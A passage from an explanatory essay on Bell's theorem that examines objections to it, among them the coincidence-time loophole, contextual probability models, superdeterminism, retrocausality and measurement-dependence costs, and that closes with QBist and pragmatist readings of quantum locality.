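The agreement is exact, but it requires discarding nearly all the data. If W is a thousandth of T₀, this rule keeps only about 0.4% of the pairs at the angles used in a CHSH test.

*Event-by-event simulation of quantum phenomena* (2007) presents such models as resolving a conflict with "the folklore about Bell's theorem", but there was no conflict. De Raedt now writes that the theorem is mathematically unassailable and that the complete data from his program cannot reproduce the quantum curve. φ is independent of the settings among all the pairs the source emits, but not among those the analyst keeps, because comparing arrival times involves both delays and so both settings. The four correlations therefore describe four different populations of pairs, while the CHSH argument requires a single population.

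This is a real example of the distinction Jaynes wanted to draw. When we learn that the analyst kept a pair, we can infer something about φ, and what we can infer depends on both settings, even though no influence passes between the stations. The extra correlation exists only because the analyst discards data after seeing both records.

### How many pairs the analyst can lose

Physicists were slow to notice this problem. According to *Bell violation with entangled photons, free of the coincidence-time loophole* (2013), until 2003 or 2004 they thought it trivially true that the timing of detections could not harm a Bell test. Larsson and Gill, in *Bell's inequality and the coincidence-time loophole*, worked out how much harm it can do. Let γ be the probability that a pair counts as coincident, taking the lowest value over the four combinations of settings. For a local model, the limit on S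 is then

S ≤ 6/γ − 4

This bound equals 2 when every pair counts, 2.67 when 90% do, and the quantum value 2√2 when about 87.9% do. At 75% it reaches 4, the largest value that four correlations can give, so the inequality no longer rules out any correlations.

Larsson and Gill also constructed a local model that reaches the limit. Before selection, the outcomes agree for three quarters of the pairs at three combinations of settings and disagree for three quarters at the fourth. The correlations are therefore +½ at the first three combinations and −½ at the fourth, so S is 2. The model then assigns local detection times so that, at each combination, about half of the quarter of pairs that go against the majority fail to coincide. Losing these pairs, only 12% of the total, raises the size of each correlation from 0.5 to 0.707.

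Missed particles are less of a problem than missed coincidences, because a local model has to lose more pairs, leaving about 71%, before it can imitate the quantum value. Coincidences give a local model more freedom because they depend on the settings at both stations, whereas whether a detector misses a particle depends only on the setting at its own station.

Experimenters can close the coincidence loophole by fixing the time slots in advance. For example, the source can emit well-separated pulses, so that a slightly delayed photon stays in its own slot. *Loopholes in Bell Inequality Tests of Local Realism* (2014) notes that experiments with pulsed sources are not vulnerable to this loophole. The 2013 paper also reanalysed a photon experiment with a continuous source and found that its results violated local realism without any assumption about which pairs coincide.

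De Raedt objects that Bell's model assumes the pairs are already known, whereas experimenters have to identify them. His example is an experiment in which Gregor Weihs and colleagues detected about 5% of the photons and paired detections that occurred within a few billionths of a second of each other. The objection is fair for that experiment, but it does not apply to loophole-free tests, which discard no trials.

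### A separate probability space for each pair of settings

Marian Kupczynski, Andrei Khrennikov and Karl Hess have each raised a version of a more general objection. An experimenter cannot measure along a and a′ at once, so no trial yields all four of the values A, A′, B and B′. On this contextual view, the four combinations of settings are four different experiments, each with its own probability space (a set of possible cases and their probabilities). A joint distribution over all four values need not exist, and Fine's theorem implies that without one, S can exceed 2.

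Data that violate the CHSH inequality indeed have no such joint distribution. But the impossibility of measuring two things together does not explain its absence. Gill and Lambare (2022), in *Kupczynski's Contextual Locally Causal Probabilistic Models Are Constrained by Bell's Theorem*, show this with a die. Charlie throws it in Kabul and sends the number to Alice in Paris and Bob in Seoul, who each toss a coin to choose a setting. On heads, they always record +1. On tails, Alice records +1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one, and Bob does the opposite. No coin can land both ways, yet a joint distribution exists:

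| Number on the die | Alice, heads | Alice, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Odd | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1/2 |

A joint distribution follows from factorization and setting independence, so Bell's proof does not need to assume one. Lambare and Franco (2020), in *A Note on Bell's Theorem Logical Consistency*, derive the inequality from those two premises while referring only to performed measurements. Laudisa (2017), in *Counterfactual Reasoning, Realism and Quantum Mechanics*, argues instead that locality justifies statements about unperformed measurements and that these statements add no separate assumption of realism. Either way, someone who denies the joint distribution still has to say which of Bell's premises fails.

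Kupczynski's more concrete proposal adds hidden variables in the measuring instruments. The source sends λ₁ to the left and λ₂ to the right. The left instrument contributes a variable λₐ, whose distribution depends on the setting a, and the right instrument contributes its own. Changing a setting brings in a different instrument variable, so the four experiments seem to need four separate probability spaces.

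Gill and Lambare replace the setting-dependent distributions in Kupczynski's model with a single distribution. They let λ be a list containing λ₁, λ₂ and an instrument variable for every possible setting, with all the instrument variables independent of one another and of the source. When the left setting is a, the left outcome depends on λ₁ and λₐ, and the entry for a′ goes unused. The four correlations are the same as in Kupczynski's model, but the distribution of λ no longer depends on the settings, so the CHSH limit of 2 applies. Physically, each instrument could draw one random number and convert it into noise by a rule that depends on its own setting.

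In his *Response* (2023), Kupczynski maintains that Bell's theorem does not constrain his contextual models. He has also proposed a version in which the joint distribution of the instrument variables can depend on both settings in any way. That version can reproduce any four correlations, but Gill and Lambare point out that it is nonlocal. What happens inside one instrument depends on the setting of the other, so the model violates locality in the instruments instead of in the outcomes.

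The same difficulty affects a newer defence of the contextual view. In *On the applicability of Kolmogorov's theory of probability*, Reddiger (2026) extends Gill and Lambare's result by proving that a broad class of contextual models obeys the CHSH limit of 2. Reddiger argues that other contextual models can exceed this limit under a strong locality requirement, and offers a "proof of concept" that reaches 4. Factorization and setting independence together imply the limit, so any such model must violate at least one of them. Reddiger's strong locality requirement is therefore weaker than the combination Bell used, and the model still needs a physical reason why randomness in two distant detectors should depend jointly on both settings.

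### Kracklauer's use of Jaynes

A. F. Kracklauer relies on Jaynes more directly, crediting him in *Time contortions in modern physics* with finding the fundamental error in Bell's reasoning. Like Jaynes, Kracklauer objects to the removal of A from P(B|A,λ). Kracklauer argues that B can depend on A because both may have a common cause in their shared past, but λ already includes any such cause. Kracklauer also points out that nobody has a "λ-meter", but Bell's formula already accounts for this by averaging over λ.

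Kracklauer backs the argument with a classical model of light. Half the time, the source sends a horizontally polarized wave to the left and a vertically polarized one to the right, and the other half it does the reverse. For polarizers at angles α and β, Kracklauer gives the coincidence probability as ½ sin²(α − β), the quantum result. Averaging over the two kinds of pair actually gives

½(cos²α sin²β + sin²α cos²β)

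With both polarizers at 45°, this is 1/4, whereas the quantum result is 0. Adding the amplitudes for the two cases before squaring gives Kracklauer's formula, but that is the quantum rule for a superposition, so the model is not a classical explanation.

In *What's Wrong with this Rebuttal?*, Kracklauer raised a different objection. The CHSH proof uses the same list of left outcomes with two different lists of right outcomes, but in an experiment these come from different batches of pairs. One could try to re-sort the batches until the lists match, but after matching the left outcomes for setting a, then the right outcomes for b′, then the left outcomes for a′, the two lists for b generally disagree. Kracklauer concluded that real data can never satisfy the conditions of the proof. David Mermin had already answered a similar complaint by Hess and Walter Philipp, noting that when the settings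 are random, each batch is a fair sample of the whole run.

Mermin's answer is sufficient, because the proof concerns averages and does not require the lists to match. If a local model produced the data, each correlation in a batch of 10,000 pairs would typically be within about 0.01 of its value for the whole run. Re-sorting can also make all the lists match, apart from rounding. When the frequencies at each station agree between batches, Fine's theorem implies that this is possible if and only if the data satisfy the CHSH inequalities. Kracklauer's test is therefore another form of the CHSH test, and a failure to make the lists match counts against local realism.

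### Successive measurements on one spin

De la Peña, Cetto and Brody objected in 1972 that Bell's four values must come from successive measurements on the same pair. Bell replied that his argument involves only one measurement on each particle, and that A and A′ are the same function of λ evaluated at different settings. Beck (2026) argues in *Bell's theorem: why probability factorisation fails* that successive measurements do explain the Bell correlations.

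If we measure one spin successively along two directions separated by an angle θ, quantum theory gives the correlation cos θ between the results for a wide range of initial states. This is the singlet correlation with the opposite sign, and Beck holds that the resemblance is not a coincidence. By the reasoning of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, the left outcome reveals the result the right particle would have given if measured along the direction used on the left. The two outcomes together then reconstruct a pair of successive measurements on the right particle. Nobody finds it mysterious that the second of two successive results depends on the first measurement, so Beck sees no need for an influence between the stations.

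But successive results have this correlation because the first instrument changes the spin. A measurement at 0° leaves the spin pointing along 0° or in the opposite direction, and a second measurement at 45° then gives the same result with probability 0.854. The particle carries information about the first setting to the second instrument, so a local model can reproduce the correlation. Beck notes that Bell had dismissed such violations for this reason.

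In the experiment with pairs, the left instrument never touches the right particle. Beck's equivalence requires the left measurement both to leave that particle alone, to preserve locality, and to disturb it, to match the quantum probabilities. If the left outcome merely reveals a value that the right particle already had, then that particle must have had a value for every direction, and Bell's sock argument shows that such values cannot match the quantum probabilities. If the left measurement instead realigns the right particle, as a first measurement would, then something has influenced it from a distance.

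Beck also claims that two spins must violate a Bell inequality if their outcomes always match, or are always opposite, at equal settings. Bell's 1964 model is a counterexample. Its outcomes are always opposite at equal settings and its correlation depends only on the angle between the settings, yet S never exceeds 2.

Beck uses an imaginary machine to show that factorization can fail for harmless reasons. The machine deals two coins that always show opposite faces, and each coin shows heads half the time. The probability of heads on the left and tails on the right is 1/2, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. Beck concludes that factorization has failed despite an obvious common cause, just as in the Bell experiment.

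This compares P(A,B) with P(A)P(B), but Bell's condition applies only after we condition on λ, which here is how the machine dealt the coins. If we know that it dealt heads to the left, for example, then heads on the left and tails on the right each have probability 1, and so does the pair. The joint probability therefore factorizes, as it does for Jaynes' two-ball urn once we know the order of the draws.

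Beck acknowledges that the coins cannot violate a Bell inequality, because they have nothing corresponding to different measurement directions. Beck does not settle what local hidden-variable theories lack, but suggests it may be quantisation, meaning that a spin measurement gives one of two results along every direction. The CHSH derivation already allows for this, since it takes every outcome to be +1 or −1 at every setting.

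## Keeping local hidden causes by giving up free choice of settings

A physicist who accepts Bell's proof can still keep locality and hidden causes by rejecting setting independence. Jaynes, who accepted that assumption, did not try this. Without setting independence, simple local models reproduce the singlet correlation exactly, and some of them need only a slight dependence between the settings and λ. It is hard to explain why the settings and λ would be dependent.

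### Common causes in the past and influences from the future

If setting independence fails, then by Bayes' theorem the settings and λ each carry information about the other. Hall (2015) points out in *The significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality* that such a failure does not show what influences what. Jaynes' distinction between inference and influence therefore applies here too.

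One possible explanation is that something long before the experiment affected both the particles and whatever chooses the settings, whether that is a random number generator or a person. This view is called superdeterminism. Strictly, the word means that λ fixes the settings completely, but many physicists use it for any dependence that comes from such a common cause.

The other explanation is retrocausality, in which the choice of a setting influences λ at the source, before the particles reach the stations. The influence runs back in time along one particle's path and then forward along the other's, so it never travels faster than light. This is close to what Jaynes called Gull's "teleological spook". It is local only in a loose sense, because the choice at one station still affects what happens at the other.

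In a Bayesian network, superdeterminism adds an arrow from λ to a setting, and retrocausality adds one from a setting to λ. Blasiak and Gallus (2024), in *Comparing the cost of violating causal assumptions in Bell experiments*, show that both diagrams give the same formula for the outcomes, so the two cannot be told apart from the records of a Bell experiment. Price (1994), in *A Neglected Route to Realism about Quantum Mechanics*, uses this equivalence. Bell had thought that giving up setting independence led to fatalism, but Price keeps the mathematics and lets the experimenters' free choices affect the particles' earlier state.

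### A local model with the exact singlet correlation

Bell's 1964 model needs only one change. As before, each pair of particles shares a direction λ, and the outcomes are

A = sign(a·λ), B = −sign(b·λ)

Here a, b and λ are arrows of length 1, and a·λ is the cosine of the angle between a and λ. In Bell's model every direction is equally likely. In the new model the probability density on the sphere is

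P(λ|a,b) = |a·λ|/2π

Directions close to a, or opposite to it, are now twice as likely as before, and directions perpendicular to a have density zero. Each outcome still depends only on λ and the local setting.

The correlation is the average of AB:

E(a,b) = −(1/2π) ∫ |a·λ| sign(a·λ) sign(b·λ) dλ = −(1/2π) ∫ (a·λ) sign(b·λ) dλ

To evaluate the integral, we split a into a part along b, which has length a·b, and a part perpendicular to b. The perpendicular part contributes nothing, because turning λ by 180° about b reverses its contribution and leaves sign(b·λ) unchanged. That leaves

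E(a,b) = −(a·b) (1/2π) ∫ |b·λ| dλ = −a·b

since the last integral equals 2π. This is −cos θ, the singlet correlation, at every angle.

When the settings are 45° apart, a quarter of all directions give equal outcomes. Most of these directions are far from a, where the new density is low, so their total probability falls from 0.25 to 0.146, the value quantum theory predicts.

Julien Degorre and colleagues published this model in 2005. Six years earlier, Nicolas and Bernard Gisin had obtained the same density from missed detections. In their version λ is uniform, but the left detector registers a particle only with probability |a·λ|. Half the particles go unrecorded, and the recorded ones have the density |a·λ|/2π. In *How much measurement independence is needed in order to demonstrate nonlocality?*, Barrett and Gisin (2010) show that any local model that relies on missed detections can be converted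 in this way into one with dependent settings. In the converted model, however, the dependence holds for every pair, so detecting every particle doesn't remove it.

### What a maximum-entropy reasoner should assume

Suppose we know how λ is distributed and how often each pair of settings occurs, but not how the two are related. Let s stand for the pair of settings. The joint entropy is

H(λ,s) = H(λ) + H(s) − I(λ:s)

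The last term is the mutual information I, the average number of bits we learn about the settings from knowing λ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when λ and the settings are independent. Since H(λ) and H(s) are fixed, the joint entropy is largest when I is zero. The maximum-entropy rule therefore gives setting independence, and assuming any dependence would require information we do not have.

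If λ is continuous, the result also requires a reference measure that treats λ and the settings separately. A measure that linked them would introduce the dependence from the start, and a follower of Jaynes has no reason to choose one without evidence of a link.

The answer changes if we add locality and the observed correlations as constraints. The hidden states and settings then cannot be independent, and maximizing their joint entropy means making their mutual information I as small as the constraints allow. For example, suppose a CHSH experiment has four equally likely hidden states and four equally likely pairs of settings. The joint entropy would be 4 bits if they were independent, but it is at most about 3.954 bits if the model must be local and reach S = 2√2.

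In that calculation, λ depends on the settings only because we impose locality. If we impose the observed correlations but not locality, maximizing entropy makes λ independent of both the settings and the outcomes, which amounts to quantum theory with nothing added. Someone already committed to local hidden causes can therefore use maximum entropy to find the least dependence they need, but the method gives no reason for that commitment.

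### How little dependence is enough

The game version of the CHSH test shows why the dependence can be so small. When the four pairs of questions are equally likely, the best plans win only 75% of the time because each fails for one pair. If that pair comes up only 14.6% of the time, and each of the other three 28.5% of the time, the players win 85.4% of their games, which matches the quantum limit. If they use four plans equally often, each failing for a different pair, every pair still comes up a quarter of the time overall, so someone who sees only the questions notices nothing unusual.

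Hall and Branciard (2020), in *Measurement-dependence cost for Bell nonlocality*, proved that this scheme uses the least possible mutual information. Knowing the plan reduces the entropy of the settings from 2 bits to 1.954 bits, so the mutual information is 0.046 bits.

A common cause in the past cannot produce exactly this pattern. If λ influences each setting separately, the two settings must be independent given λ, but with probabilities of 14.6%, 28.5%, 28.5% and 28.5% they are not. At best, a common cause makes the unfavourable setting at each station come up 38.3% of the time, so that both come up together 14.6% of the time. This requires 0.080 bits of information. Hall had earlier shown that a further variable in the past can produce any dependence between λ and the settings. But that variable affects the settings too, so its information counts towards the total.

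Other models reproduce the singlet correlation at every angle. Hall (2010), in *Local deterministic model of singlet state correlations*, starts from Bell's model and divides the directions λ into those that give equal outcomes and those that give opposite outcomes. He gives each group its quantum probability and spreads it evenly within the group. The mutual information between λ and the settings depends on which settings the experimenters use, and is greatest, about 0.066 bits, when the settings are always about 24° apart.

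For the |a·λ| model, let u = |a·λ|. The density is 2u times the uniform one, and u itself has density 2u between 0 and 1. If all left settings are equally likely, the mutual information is

I = ∫₀¹ 2u log₂(2u) du = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.279 bits

Barrett and Gisin also converted a model in which the left station sends the right station a one-bit message. They made the message part of λ, so the stations don't need to communicate during the experiment. Because the message depends on the left setting, so does λ. The mutual information between λ and the settings cannot exceed the one bit in the message, and it is about 0.85 bits when the settings are random directions.

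The simplest model comes from Carl Brans, who in 1988 gave the first explicit local model of this kind. In Hall's version, λ is the pair of outcomes, distributed with the quantum probabilities for the settings that will be used.

| Model | What it reproduces | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Settings influence λ | S = 2√2 | 0.046 |
| Common cause influences both settings | S = 2√2 | 0.080 |
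| Only one station's setting depends on λ | S = 2√2 | 0.128 |
| λ fixes both settings | S = 2√2 | 2 |
| Hall's two groups of directions | Singlet, all angles | at most 0.066 |
| Density proportional to the size of a·λ | Singlet, all angles | 0.279 |
| Converted one-bit message | Singlet, all angles | at most 1 |
| Brans' list of outcomes | Singlet, all angles | at most 1 |

Whether the dependence looks small also varies with how we measure it. Hall's 2010 paper uses the largest change that a different choice of settings can make to the probability of any statement about λ. By that measure, the singlet correlation requires a change of about 14 percentage points. Blasiak and Gallus instead use the fraction of trials in which the extra influence must operate. Trials without it contribute at most 2 to the average S, and trials with it at most 4, so reaching 2√2 requires the influence in at least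 41% of trials. They prove that this fraction is the same whether the influence runs faster than light, backwards in time or from λ to a setting, so by their measure free choice must be violated as often as locality would have to be.

### The case for dependent settings

Brans argued that a determinist should expect the settings to depend on λ. If past events fix everything, they fix the settings too, and in a fully causal world physical quantities generally share causes. Setting independence would then be the assumption that needs explaining. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has developed such a view, in which the world is a deterministic system of tiny cells and quantum states describe it statistically.

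Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer defended superdeterminism in 2020 as a way to keep physics local and deterministic and to explain why measurements have definite outcomes. In Palmer's proposal, the laws of nature allow only some states of the universe. A state in which the experimenter measured the same particles at a different setting may not be among them, and in that case the question of what the result would have been has no answer.

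Physicists usually justify setting independence by appealing to free will. Hall replies that random number generators, which have no free will, choose the settings in real tests. He adds that experimenters can use any settings as often as they like without contradicting these models. He also points out that conservation laws restrict what people can do, yet nobody considers them a threat to free will. These replies show that setting dependence is compatible with our experience of choosing. But energy conservation is an exact law with many other consequences, and none of the models in the table comes from such a law. Hall concedes that a model based on a conserved quantity would be far more compelling.

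We normally assume that two systems are independent before they interact, but not afterwards. Jaynes' diffusion calculation made an assumption of this kind, that the knocks a sugar molecule receives do not depend on where it started. But the basic laws of physics hardly distinguish past from future. Price therefore finds "surprisingly little justification" for dismissing retrocausality, the idea that a later measurement affects an earlier state. Ken Wharton and Nathan Argaman reviewed retrocausal theories in 2020. In these theories, what happens between source and detector is the solution of a problem with conditions at both ends, much as the shape of a vibrating string depends on how both ends are held.

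A familiar objection is that influences on the past lead to contradictions. An experimenter who could read λ before choosing the setting could choose one that does not fit λ. The |a·λ| model avoids this contradiction only if nobody can read λ in advance. Quantum theory makes that restriction plausible, because measuring a particle early disturbs it and counts as a measurement with its own setting.

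### Fine-tuning

In the |a·λ| model, the left setting affects λ and λ affects the right outcome. We might therefore expect the right-hand results to reveal the left setting. They do not, because opposite directions λ and −λ are equally likely, and they give opposite outcomes at the right station. Suppose we disturb this balance slightly, with a small number ε:

P(λ|a,b) = (|a·λ|/2π) [1 + ε sign(a·λ)]

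The correlation remains −cos θ, but the average outcome on the right becomes −ε cos θ. If ε is 0.1, the right station records +1 in 45% of trials when the settings are equal and in 55% when they are opposite. Under the retrocausal reading, the left experimenter could use this difference to send messages faster than light. Under the superdeterministic reading, nobody controls the setting, but the outcomes on the right would still vary with it. Quantum theory predicts no such variation, so ε must be exactly zero.

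Physicists call a causal model fine-tuned when an independence in the data holds only for special values of the model's parameters and does not follow from its causal diagram. Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens proved in 2015 that every classical causal model that violates a Bell inequality without allowing signals is fine-tuned.

The theorem also covers models with faster-than-light influences, so it does not count specifically against dependent settings. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, for example, these influences stay hidden only if the particles' positions have exactly the distribution that quantum theory gives. Supporters can reply that a symmetry might explain the special values. A law that treated λ and −λ alike would make ε zero, just as the symmetry of a balanced coin explains why heads and tails are equally likely. Hossenfelder and Palmer also object that we cannot call a value improbable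 without a probability distribution over the possible values, and nobody has one for the initial state of the universe. The symmetry reply is better, but it succeeds only if the symmetry belongs to an independently motivated theory, and in the |a·λ| model we simply assumed it.

Superdeterminism has a further problem that retrocausality partly avoids. Experimenters can choose settings with many kinds of random number generator, or from digits of π, films or the weather, and past events must make the settings depend on λ in the right way whichever method is used. Shimony, Horne and Clauser imagined two physicists, their secretaries and the manufacturer of the apparatus all unwittingly conspiring to pick the right settings. In a retrocausal theory the method does not matter, because only the setting actually used influences λ.

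### What happens to other experiments

Scientists constantly rely on random choices being independent of whatever they are studying, and even a dependence that sounds negligible in bits can ruin a trial. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which patients receive a useless drug, and half of all patients would recover anyway. If the coin and the patients' prospects share 0.046 bits of information, the smallest amount that reproduces S = 2√2, about 63% of the treated patients could recover, compared with 37% of the untreated.

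If we accept unexplained dependence in a Bell experiment, it is hard to see why we should reject it in a drug trial. Hall's 2015 paper strengthens this objection by showing that, without setting independence, a local deterministic model can reproduce any correlations, including ones that would appear to allow faster-than-light signals. So if any dependence is allowed, no experimental result could count against locality.

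Defenders answer that the dependence matters only for delicate quantum systems and averages out in large ones, such as patients. This is possible, but it has to follow from a theory that specifies how large the dependence is in each case. Hossenfelder has proposed looking for signs of the dependence in repeated measurements on small, cold systems, where successive results might be less random than quantum theory predicts. Defenders of a retrocausal theory can answer more easily, since the experimenter's choice remains free and affects only particles on their way to being measured, but they still have to explain why the influence stops there.

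People can also build devices whose settings depend on the hidden causes. Hall and Branciard point out that a dishonest manufacturer could sell a source and random number generators that secretly share information. The buyer would see violations of the CHSH inequality and trust the equipment to produce secret keys, even though the manufacturer knew every outcome in advance. Cryptographers therefore take the assumption of independent settings seriously, whatever they think of superdeterminism as a theory of nature.

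### Settings from starlight and quasars

Experimenters cannot prove that the settings are independent of λ, but they can restrict when a common cause could have acted. In 2014 Jason Gallicchio, Andrew Friedman and David Kaiser proposed choosing the settings with light from distant objects. A telescope at each station collects the light, and the colour of an arriving photon determines the setting. Any event that affected both the colour and λ must then have happened far in the past, unless something altered the light on its way.

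Johannes Handsteiner and colleagues did this in Vienna in 2017 with light from stars in our galaxy. Their results violated the CHSH inequality, and any common cause would have had to act at least about 600 years earlier. The next year Dominik Rauch and colleagues used quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies, observed from La Palma in the Canary Islands. The light had left the two quasars about 7.8 and 12.2 billion years earlier. Assuming the detected photon pairs were a fair sample, the results violated the inequality by 9.3 standard deviations. This excludes common causes from 96% of the region of space and time that could have influenced the experiment.

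In another project, the BIG Bell Test, about 100,000 volunteers produced random digits by playing an online game in 2016. Laboratories around the world used the digits to choose settings and also found violations.

The quasar test makes a common cause much harder to believe in. The colours of photons from two distant galaxies would have to match hidden properties of particles that a laser produced on La Palma billions of years later. The test does not exclude a cause near the beginning of the universe, which 't Hooft's view allows. It also does not test retrocausality, where the setting influences λ no matter how the experimenters chose it.

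Quantum networks can test local models without any choice of settings. Del Santo and Gisin describe a triangle of three stations, with three separate sources that each send particles to a different pair of stations. Each station always makes the same measurement. Quantum theory predicts results that no local model can reproduce if the sources are independent, or even if they retain only an arbitrarily small degree of independence. Someone who rejects free choice to keep local hidden causes must therefore also accept that separate sources depend on one another. A local model can still reproduce the results if the stations have memory of earlier rounds and have coordinated slightly beforehand, because they can then imitate a shared source. Del Santo and Gisin regard this loophole as the network counterpart of superdeterminism and say that no experiment can rule it out.

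### Correlations that partial dependence cannot explain

The CHSH inequality is a weak test of dependent settings, because a local model can reach 2√2 even if every λ leaves every pair of settings at least a 14.6% chance. A different test, based on an argument that Lucien Hardy published in the early 1990s, is much stronger. Pairs in a certain partly entangled state give results with these properties:

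- With settings a and b′, the outcomes are never +1 on the left and −1 on the right.
- With settings a′ and b, they are never −1 on the left and +1 on the right.
- With settings a′ and b′, they are never both +1.
- With settings a and b, they are both +1 in about 9% of trials.

Suppose λ fixes the outcomes locally and gives +1 for both a and b. By the first property it must also give +1 for b′, and by the second, +1 for a′. The settings a′ and b′ would then both give +1, which never happens. No such λ can exist, so the 9% in the last property is impossible.

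This argument works even if λ depends on the settings, as long as every λ sometimes occurs with every pair of settings. However rarely that happens, each forbidden result would eventually appear. *Arbitrarily small amount of measurement independence is sufficient to manifest quantum nonlocality* (2014) derives testable inequalities from this idea. Djeylan Aktas and colleagues violated one of them with photons in 2015, which excluded a much wider range of models in which λ depends on the settings than a CHSH test could.

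Vieira, Ramanathan and Cabello (2024), in *Test of the physical significance of Bell nonlocality*, also exclude combining a strong dependence with a little action at a distance. Let ε be the most that the distant setting can change the probability of any local result once λ is known. They prove that, if the three forbidden results never occur and every λ allows every pair of settings, the probability in the fourth property is at most 1 − (1 − ε)². For one pair of particles this probability is 9%, which excludes every ε below 0.046.

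To exclude larger values of ε, Vieira and colleagues measure N pairs at once, with the same setting for all the particles at a station. The probability that at least one pair gives two +1s is 1 − (1 − 0.0902)ᴺ. For ten pairs this is 0.61, which excludes every ε below 0.377. As N grows the probability approaches 1, which excludes every model with ε below 1 unless some λ gives a pair of settings zero probability. Real equipment occasionally produces forbidden results, so Vieira and colleagues also derive an inequality that allows for errors. It penalises those results more heavily as the smallest permitted chance of a pair of settings decreases, so excluding nearly complete dependence requires very accurate equipment.

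Vieira and colleagues conclude that, in a hidden-variable model, either the settings must depend completely on λ or the outcomes must depend completely on distant settings. By "complete" they mean only that some λ gives some pair of settings zero probability, which is much weaker than λ fixing the settings. A local model can reproduce the results for a single pair of particles if λ excludes one of the four pairs of settings in about 18% of trials and is independent of the settings in the rest. The mutual information between λ and the settings is then only about 0.075 bits.

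The result therefore rules out theories in which λ only makes some settings a little more likely than others. It adds no constraint to strict superdeterminism, in which λ already fixes the settings. Retrocausal theories are also compatible with the result if an experimenter's choice prevents certain hidden states from occurring at the source.

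## Keeping the Bayesian view and giving up classical hidden causes

Models with dependent settings keep Jaynes' hidden causes and give up free choice. Many physicists who treat quantum probabilities as Bayesian instead accept Bell's proof, free choice and locality, and stop looking for the hidden causes λ. The best-known view of this kind is QBism, originally short for "Quantum Bayesianism".

### From Jaynes' priors to personal ones

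QBism grew out of work by Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, and was originally closer to Jaynes' view than it is now. In 2002 they argued that anyone who has the most information quantum theory allows about a system must assign it one particular quantum state. Jaynes likewise held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities.

The singlet experiment, in which Alice measures the left particle and Bob the right, poses a problem for this position. The state that Alice must assign to Bob's particle depends on the direction she measures. If everyone in her position must assign that state, it looks like a fact about the particle, which brings back Einstein's worry that her choice changes something distant. By 2007 the three physicists had concluded that even a prediction made with certainty is a personal judgment. Blake Stacey, who also works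 on QBism, discusses discarded ideas from this period in the 2019 essay *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism*.

Fuchs, Mermin and Schack (2013), in *An Introduction to QBism*, define a person's probabilities by the bets that person would accept. The only constraint is that the bets must not guarantee a loss. Suppose someone gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to get back $1. Avoiding all such losses leads to the ordinary rules of probability, which Cox had derived from consistency.

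Avoiding losses does not determine a prior, so two people with the same data can disagree without either making a mistake. QBists therefore give the maximum-entropy rule no special authority. Mermin (2013), in *Annotated Interview with a QBist in the Making*, prefers the B in QBism to stand for Bruno de Finetti, a pioneer of personal probability, rather than for Bayes.

### Certainty about a distant particle

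Suppose both experimenters measure vertically and Alice finds +1. She then assigns probability 1 to Bob getting −1. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen would conclude that something real on Bob's side corresponds to that value. Fuchs and colleagues reject this step. Alice's probability of 1 means that she would pay any price below a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if Bob gets −1. It measures her confidence and does not imply that anything on Bob's side will cause that outcome. In their view, a measurement creates its outcome, so Bob's value did not exist before he measured.

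This position is consistent. A Bayesian who denies that a probability of 0.99 is a property of the particle has no obvious reason to treat a probability of 1 differently. If a probability of 1 is not a property of the particle either, the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen argument of 1935 fails, and so does any version of Bell's 1964 proof that uses it to derive definite outcomes.

But this does not refute Bell's later proof, which starts from factorization and does not rely on certainty. The CHSH limit fails at 45°, where nobody is certain of any outcome. QBists therefore also have to reject λ. Fuchs and colleagues argue that λ has no place in physics because it appears nowhere in quantum theory and corresponds to nothing in anyone's experience. Jaynes would have objected that a better theory may include what another leaves out. Bell's theorem gives QBists a better reason to reject λ, since no λ can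 explain the correlations if locality and free choice hold.

### What QBists mean by locality

In 2013 Fuchs and colleagues gave a very short argument that QBism is local. They hold that quantum theory relates one person's experiences to one another. Nobody travels faster than light, so a light signal could always connect any two of those experiences. Joe Henson pointed out in 2015 that the same argument would count even a theory with faster-than-light messages as local, because someone who received such messages would also experience them one after another.

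DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2026), in *QBism on Locality and Nonlocality*, concede the point and offer a better argument. They describe the experiment only from Alice's side. In her calculation, Bob's setting b and outcome B are the answers she expects when she asks him what he did and found. If she believes that influences cannot travel faster than light, her choice of setting must not change her probabilities for b or B, though her outcome may, because she learns from it.

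In Jarrett's terms, DeBrota and colleagues keep independence from the distant setting and drop independence from the distant outcome. Jaynes wanted to do the same with his urn, but given the hidden causes he hoped for, Bob's result would have added no information. Without such causes, Alice can treat the change in her probabilities as pure inference.

The new argument also allows that QBists could be wrong about locality. If experiments ever forced Alice to make her probabilities for Bob's outcome depend on her choice of setting, she would have to accept action at a distance. Requiring that they not depend on it is a weak condition, though. DeBrota and colleagues note that it permits any CHSH value up to 4, so it does not explain why the quantum maximum is 2√2.

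This requires QBists to treat outcomes as personal. For Alice, Bob's outcome does not exist until she learns it. They apply the same reasoning to Eugene Wigner's thought experiment, in which a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner waits outside. The friend has an outcome, but Wigner has none until he asks. DeBrota and colleagues accept a result by Jacques Pienaar that QBists cannot always place different people's outcomes in a single spacetime.

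### Healey's objective chances

Healey (2026), in *A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics*, agrees that a quantum state does not describe a system, but thinks there is a correct state to assign. The correct state depends on what Healey calls an agent-situation, which is a place and time together with the information that could physically have reached it, whether or not anyone is there. Healey's view is closer to Jaynes's than QBism is, because accessible information fixes the probabilities, rather than personal opinion.

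Healey's example uses pairs of photons whose polarizations always match. Alice and Bob set their polarizers to the same angle, and each photon passes with probability 1/2. Suppose Bob's photon passes. At a place that light from his detector has reached, the chance that Alice's photon will pass is 1. At Alice's polarizer, where no information about Bob's result could have arrived, the chance is 1/2. Both values are correct, and neither is a property of Alice's photon.

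Healey distinguishes these chances from rational opinion. Someone near Bob who has not looked at the detector should think Alice's photon has an even chance of passing. After looking, they should be certain it will pass. Looking changes their opinion, but the chance at that place was already 1. Bell required that specifying a distant result not change local probabilities. Healey replies that Bob's result changes only opinions, because it is inaccessible at Alice's polarizer and the chance near Bob's detector already reflects it.

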